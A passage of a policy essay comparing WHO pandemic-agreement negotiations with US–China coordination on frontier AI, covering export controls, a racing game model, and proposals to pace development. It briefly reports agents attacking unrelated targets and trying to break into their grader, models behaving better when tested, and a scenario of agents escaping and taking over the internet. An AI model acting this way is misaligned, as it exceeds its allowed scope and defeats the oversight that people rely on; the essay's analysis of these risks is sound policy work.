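The agreement does less about export bans, only recognising "the importance of ensuring" that emergency trade measures are targeted and temporary. Even if a manufacturer signs a contract with the WHO, its own government could still stop it from exporting the doses, as happened to the Serum Institute.

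None of this is in force yet, because Article 12 leaves the details to an annex that members have not finished. Countries can sign the agreement only after the annex is adopted, under the resolution the WHO (2025) published with it. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Article 12 also requires all parts of the PABS system to start at the same time, so rich countries cannot collect samples now and negotiate over vaccines later. If a pandemic began tomorrow, governments would share samples and vaccines only as much as they chose to, much like in 2020.

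The annex was due in May 2026, but members now aim to finish it for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The ninth round of talks ended in November without agreement, though a co-chair, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, described considerable progress on both access and benefits. Three more rounds are due between January and March (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

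### What the negotiators cannot settle

The hardest dispute is about when a company's obligations begin. In December 2025, more than 80 countries, mostly African states and members of a bloc called the Group for Equity, submitted draft standard contracts that anyone would have to accept before receiving a pathogen sample or sequence. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and push users to get their data elsewhere (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). The EU's chief negotiator has called the developing countries' position a "transactional approach". Indonesia answered that there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026).

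Two models are now under discussion. Under the Africa Group's model, countries or regions would keep the samples and raw data, and manufacturers would get access only after signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The EU's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer several kinds of access. Both include binding contracts and an identifier that follows each sample and its sequence, so they differ less than the speeches suggest.

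Negotiators also disagree about international emergencies short of a pandemic. Some rich countries want access to pathogens that could cause one, but do not want to promise vaccines in return. A developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*) that without benefits at the early stages "we will not be able to take obligations to share". Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, a campaign group that sides with developing countries, but the point is hard to dismiss because most outbreaks never become pandemics, so a country could share samples for decades and get nothing back.

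The United States has left the WHO and will probably stay out whatever the annex says. Its government would then have no duty to let companies such as Pfizer and Moderna export the reserved share.

### Can a country withhold a virus?

Knowledge Ecology International, a Washington group that campaigns on access to medicines, thinks developing countries are wrong to rely on control over pathogen data for bargaining power. In its September 2026 briefing, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that this control gives them little power because the data are not exclusive. Several countries may hold the same virus, so a company refused by one can go to another. Love adds that restrictions would hinder the scientists whose work everyone needs, and that proving which sample a vaccine came from may be impractical.

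A made-up example shows how weak the lever is. Suppose a vaccine maker gains 1 unit for every day it starts earlier. If a second country will publish the same sequence in 10 days, the first can ask for at most 10 units. If the maker had no other source for a year, it could ask for 365. In January 2020 Thailand found a case within two weeks of the first alert, so China could have held out for very little. (It would also have done great harm by trying, since those are the days when a test matters most.)

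Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, as Cullinan reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). That is true, and a company may prefer signing a contract to taking a legal risk. This is a reason to want an orderly system, but it doesn't show that a country could force others to accept one by withholding data.

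Love would instead enforce benefit-sharing when governments authorise and buy the finished product, a step no vaccine maker can avoid. But the most valuable markets are in the rich countries that bought up the doses in 2021, and those countries have the least reason to use this power for others. Large developing countries with their own regulators, such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, could use it together, though a threat to refuse a vaccine during a pandemic is not very credible.

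### Who holds what in AI

In the pandemic bargain, one group of countries is likely to find the pathogen and another makes the vaccines, so each has something to trade. With frontier AI, however, the United States and China hold most of the dangerous information and most of the benefits. Kenya cannot offer the United States early test results from an American model, but it can offer a market, sites for data centres and reports of harm that a developer would not see from its home country.

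Some of the things on the AI side are much easier to withhold than a virus sequence.

| What others want | Who holds it | Can the holder still withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of a new virus | The country that finds it first | Only until another country finds a case |
| Use of a closed model | Mostly American developers | Yes, at any time |
| Weights of a published model | Anyone who has downloaded them | No, only later versions |
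| Advanced AI chips | American designers and their Asian manufacturers | New chips, but hardly those already delivered |
| Tests of unreleased models | Developers and the institutes they admit | Yes, unless an outsider notices the problem |

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can give a foreign government access and later withdraw it. This makes access a bargaining tool, as in the 365-day case of the vaccine maker example, until someone publishes an equally good model. The United States and its developers could offer early use of strong models to governments that report incidents and accept joint testing. Those governments could use the models to find and repair flaws in their hospitals and power grids, for example. Access to a model cannot be used this way once its weights are public.

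Love's argument applies more strongly to frontier AI than to vaccines, because governments can make evaluation a condition of sale. The EU already does a version of this through its AI Office. But a government's leverage depends on the size of its market, and a developer can choose not to sell there. In 2024 Meta kept a new multimodal model out of the EU, blaming its unpredictable rules. A small country that tried the same would lose the product, so it would need to act with others. Conditions of sale also don't cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory.

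### Export controls in Washington and Beijing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 7 October 2022, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) notes. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. In principle, Washington could sell more chips to Chinese data centres that accept inspectors. But that would trade away the lead the controls are meant to protect, and Washington could not take back chips it had already shipped.

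On 16 October 2026, China published its own draft controls, which would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, says that 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, agents that serve critical infrastructure or defence, and designs for stacked AI chips. Models trained on less sensitive "important data" would face restrictions, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

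*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, even if the models contain controlled technology. Beijing wants oversight when a company hands over the technology itself or deploys it on servers abroad. Open-source releases would get simpler licensing, and anything already public is exempt. Treating services and technology transfers differently is sensible because a government can cut off a service later but can't recover a file once it has been shared.

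The draft could both help and hurt the bargain. Chinese developers have been giving their models away, which left Beijing with little to offer, and licences would give it something to grant on conditions. But foreign start-ups and research institutes have built on these models and could lose access to them. Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), writes that Beijing is not cutting off access now but is making clear that it can. In July, Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. That same month, Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, described both governments as tightening control over frontier AI even as they prepared to talk.

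Neither government has offered to relax its controls in return for incident reports or outside evaluation. Either could break a promise of access as suddenly as India stopped its vaccine exports. When Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company could not promise anyone continued use of them. A country that reported honestly in exchange for access would need a promise from the government that can block the export, as well as from the developer.

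The same bargain can work for frontier AI if governments that host the strongest developers commit in advance to provide specific access in return for reports and independent tests, and keep that commitment during an emergency of their own. It can cover closed models and future chips, but not models whose weights are already public, because their developers can no longer withhold access.

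## Rivalry, spillovers and the limits of the comparison

A country near the back of the queue for vaccines could still do a lot to protect itself from COVID-19. New Zealand closed its border and kept deaths low in 2020, whatever other governments were doing. It also lost most of its foreign tourists, and many families were separated for months. Countries with long land borders, or with many people who had to go out to earn a day's wage, could hardly copy it. But every government could do something to lower its own death toll.

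A government without frontier developers has no practical equivalent of closing the border against a severe AI accident abroad. Repairing hospital software and keeping unreliable agents out of ministries will help it against ordinary criminals, but would help much less if a large group of AI agents escaped from a foreign developer and took over the internet. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks this could become possible within six to twelve months (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The government could disconnect from the internet, but that would itself do much of the damage.

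### Weakest links, total effort and restraint

Shared problems differ in how countries' efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes several kinds in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and three of them apply to the pandemic and AI.

| Kind of problem | What decides the outcome | In a pandemic | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Containing a new disease where it starts | Keeping the strongest models contained during tests |
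| Total effort | The sum of what all countries do | Reducing infections, and with them the chance of new variants | Repairing software and catching criminals who use AI |
| Mutual restraint | Whether countries hold back from something tempting | Not blocking vaccine exports | Not racing ahead of safety work |

COVID-19 was mainly a total-effort problem. Each infection a country prevented gave the virus fewer chances to spread and mutate, but most of the benefit went to the country's own people. A government therefore had good reason to act even if its neighbours did little.

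Preventing a severe AI accident is a weakest-link problem because the risk depends heavily on the least careful of a few developers. The remedy is mutual restraint, in which the states that host these developers hold them back. This is harder to achieve than the eradication of smallpox, the classic weakest-link problem, which threatened every country until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. Countries that were slow to eliminate smallpox mostly lacked money and vaccinators, which richer countries could supply. A state that races to build stronger AI does so by choice, and foreign aid will not change that choice.

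### Two states in a race

Suppose two rival states can each race to build stronger AI or hold their developers back. A state that races alone gains 8 units of wealth and power, and its rival loses 8. If both race, these effects cancel. Each state that races also adds a 5% chance of an accident in which each state would lose 100 units, an expected loss of 5 units for each.

The table shows what one state can expect, first with an accident that costs 100 and then with one that costs 200.

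| The state's choice | Loss of 100, rival holds back | Loss of 100, rival races | Loss of 200, rival holds back | Loss of 200, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −13 | 0 | −18 |
| Race | 3 | −10 | −2 | −20 |

With a loss of 100, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing brings 8 − 5 = 3 instead of 0. If the rival races, racing brings −10, while holding back brings −8 − 5 = −13. Both therefore race and end up at −10, although each would have had 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 3 by racing. An agreement to hold back would need a penalty of more than 3 for breaking it.

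With a loss of 200, each racer imposes an expected loss of 10, which is more than the 8 it can win. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does, so neither state needs a treaty to stop racing. The same is true if the loss stays at 100 but both governments come to believe that each racer adds a 10% risk instead of 5%. Agreement about the evidence can therefore remove the conflict itself, not just help the two governments negotiate.

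However, convincing one government is not enough. If only one state believes in the 10% risk, it will hold back while the other races, and by its own estimate its payoff will be −18. A third country with no developers bears the same expected accident losses but cannot choose whether to race.

### What the example leaves out

The example's most important simplification is that the gain from racing alone stays the same while the danger grows. A model that could take over a network by accident could probably also do so if ordered to, so evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. If the gain from racing alone doubled to 16 along with the loss, both states would race again.

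States can also choose something between a race and a stop. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the likely next demands of safety campaigners, outside audits and location checks for chips, would add perhaps 1% to costs. In the example, 1% of a gain of 8 is 0.08. If a safeguard that reduced the gain by that much also cut a racer's accident risk from 5% to 4%, it would lower the racer's own expected loss by 1 unit, so a state should adopt it without waiting for its rival. The dilemma arises only with safeguards that would make a state lose its place in the race.

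Both states would also benefit from faster progress, such as new medicines, so each would lose something by holding back even if its rival did the same. Each "state" is a government and several companies, which may want different things. Real rivals meet more than once, and a government that expects to deal with the other for decades has reason to keep its promises, unless it thinks the winner's lead will be permanent.

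### The proposals to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He gives two reasons for changing course. The first is that AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since the summer. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He worries that more capable agents that behaved as badly could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

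Pacing, as he uses the word, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
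3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace development. But the companies had not agreed on what to slow. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, ask whether a limit should apply to models' abilities, to computing power, or to how a company divides its resources between existing models and new ones.

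Leicht adds that if one major developer refuses, "we still face almost as much risk". That is true if the danger comes mostly from whichever developer is furthest ahead and the one that refuses is at or near the front. If every developer adds its own separate risk, as in the example, each one that slows down reduces the total risk.

### Beijing's reply

China is essential to the third step, as Amodei acknowledges. But he also calls a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, and he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted action against chip smuggling and China's remote use of data centres abroad.

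Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. President Trump was no keener, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump and Amodei both think the potential gains are enormous, and they differ mainly over how large the losses could be.

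ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, while Beijing says the United States wants a monopoly.

China has another reason to refuse besides distrust. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In the example, suppose a treaty froze the American lead and left China 12 units worse off, while a race would let China catch up. With an accident loss of 100, China would get −12 from the treaty and −10 from the race, so it would refuse even if it trusted Washington completely. The treaty would be better for China if it came with a benefit worth more than 2 units, such as access to American models, or if the accident loss were 200, which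 would lower China's payoff from the race to −20.

Goldstein and Salib want Washington to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The threat could lower what China expects to gain from racing, but it might also confirm Beijing's suspicion that safety is a pretext for containment.

Singer thinks China's refusal reflects the state of relations with Washington and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In one hint of concern, the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent AI security risks, though the ministry probably counts threats to Communist Party rule among those risks. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI Dialogue* (2026) proposed that the two governments define which safety concerns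 are urgent and share research. These steps are small, but they could bring the two sides' estimates of the loss closer together, which matters more than goodwill in the example.

Neither government has since published any limit on development, though American opinion leans towards one. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), a blog post by josefely, cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast. It is written partly for people who want a slowdown for everyday reasons, such as lost jobs, and have not considered why one country cannot usefully slow down alone.

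### Is a joint slowdown legal?

Companies face the same dilemma as states, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to supply less, because such agreements usually harm customers. Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

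The subscribers who sued the four companies argue that a slowdown lowers the value of what they pay for. Their lead lawyer says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. A court will have to decide whether executives made an agreement by publicly endorsing an essay.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a different reason for doubt. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him saying, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulation together. He argued that regulation would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with one another. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress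 and regulators about a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei asked for in his essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks to use until Washington has leaders willing to act.

These critics are right that the leading companies would profit from a pause that froze their lead. That is a reason to limit what the companies may discuss, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The companies may also need less permission than they think. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

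In July 2020 the US Justice Department told six drug companies that it would not challenge, on antitrust grounds, their plan to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments. The plan was easy to approve because the companies were cooperating to produce more. AI companies could probably share incident reports and test results on similar terms, but an agreement to develop more slowly would be much harder to approve.

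A law would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with one another. It would also bind a developer that refused to join. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an older essay from AI Impacts, counts requiring developers to show that a system is safe before building it as one way of slowing down, so the law would not need to cap the pace of development. But the president opposes slowing down, and Leicht thinks Congress is unlikely to act in time.

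### What AI researchers made of the pandemic in 2020

AI safety researchers were arguing over the comparison with COVID-19 within months of the first lockdowns. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna considered a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over years instead of suddenly. People expected this to be safer because institutions could learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and reach agreement in time. Krakovna pointed out that the pandemic had offered the same three advantages and most institutions had wasted them. They had not generalised the lessons of SARS to a virus that spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning but did not stock up on protective equipment. People were still calling the virus overblown in March 2020.

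Readers who replied to the post raised several objections.

- Governments took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March. This was too slow for a virus but would be ample if AI gave them years.
- Nobody could stop new viruses from appearing, whereas developers can avoid releasing a dangerous model. Krakovna answered that people can also make pandemics less likely, for example by improving laboratory safety.
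- The pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus came from nowhere in early 2020. Others replied that experts had been warning of a coronavirus outbreak for years.
- The causes of bad behaviour in AI would change little as systems grew stronger, while COVID-19 brought new problems, such as worldwide shortages of supplies. The reader who made this argument later conceded that governments had also failed at problems they already understood.

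Another reader was gloomier than Krakovna and expected AI risk to become politicized, with dangerous systems finding human allies who would block a response.

The record since then supports each side in part. Krakovna was too pessimistic about learning, at least for places with recent outbreaks, since South Korea and Taiwan responded well because of MERS and SARS. She later wrote that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that smaller AI disasters could teach institutions to respond. The objection about time now looks weaker. If Amodei is right about six to twelve months, two months is a large part of the time available. Four and a half months after the Hugging Face breach, governments had produced mostly statements.

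### Harder and easier than a virus

Several differences from the pandemic make coordination on AI harder. People want AI, and Amodei himself thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A government that restricts AI gives up some of its benefits, and those who profit from it will resist. Lockdowns were also very costly, but the virus had no benefits to give up, and no company made money by selling it.

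AI systems may also act against their safeguards. The coronavirus evolved to escape immunity, but only through random mutation and selection. Some AI models, by contrast, notice when they are being tested and behave better during the test, which makes it harder for a government to show its rivals that its safeguards work.

The pandemic also came in waves, which gave governments second chances. Britain locked down too late in March 2020, but its ministries, hospitals and scientists were still intact the next winter, when it could decide differently. Governments could learn from a lesser AI accident in the same way, but after a severe loss of control they might have no chance to apply the lesson.

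Private ownership of AI both hinders and helps regulation. Developers control much of the evidence and can pay to influence the rules, but a court or regulator can order them to stop, which is impossible with a virus.

The greatest advantage is the small number of developers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies, because training a frontier model takes so many advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified rules for frontier AI should be able to import advanced chips. In the two-state example, losing chip imports would be the penalty that makes breaking an agreement unattractive.

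Belfield says that his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on computing power, for instance if better algorithms made training cheaper. Chinese companies have already built powerful models without the most advanced American chips, and AI that helps design its successors may find cheaper ways to train them. Governments may therefore lose the advantage they now have of dealing with only a small number of developers.

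New Zealand protected itself well on its own in 2020, but a country could not do the same in a severe AI accident. Rivalry during the pandemic mostly meant competing for vaccines. It matters more for AI because the competition itself creates the danger.
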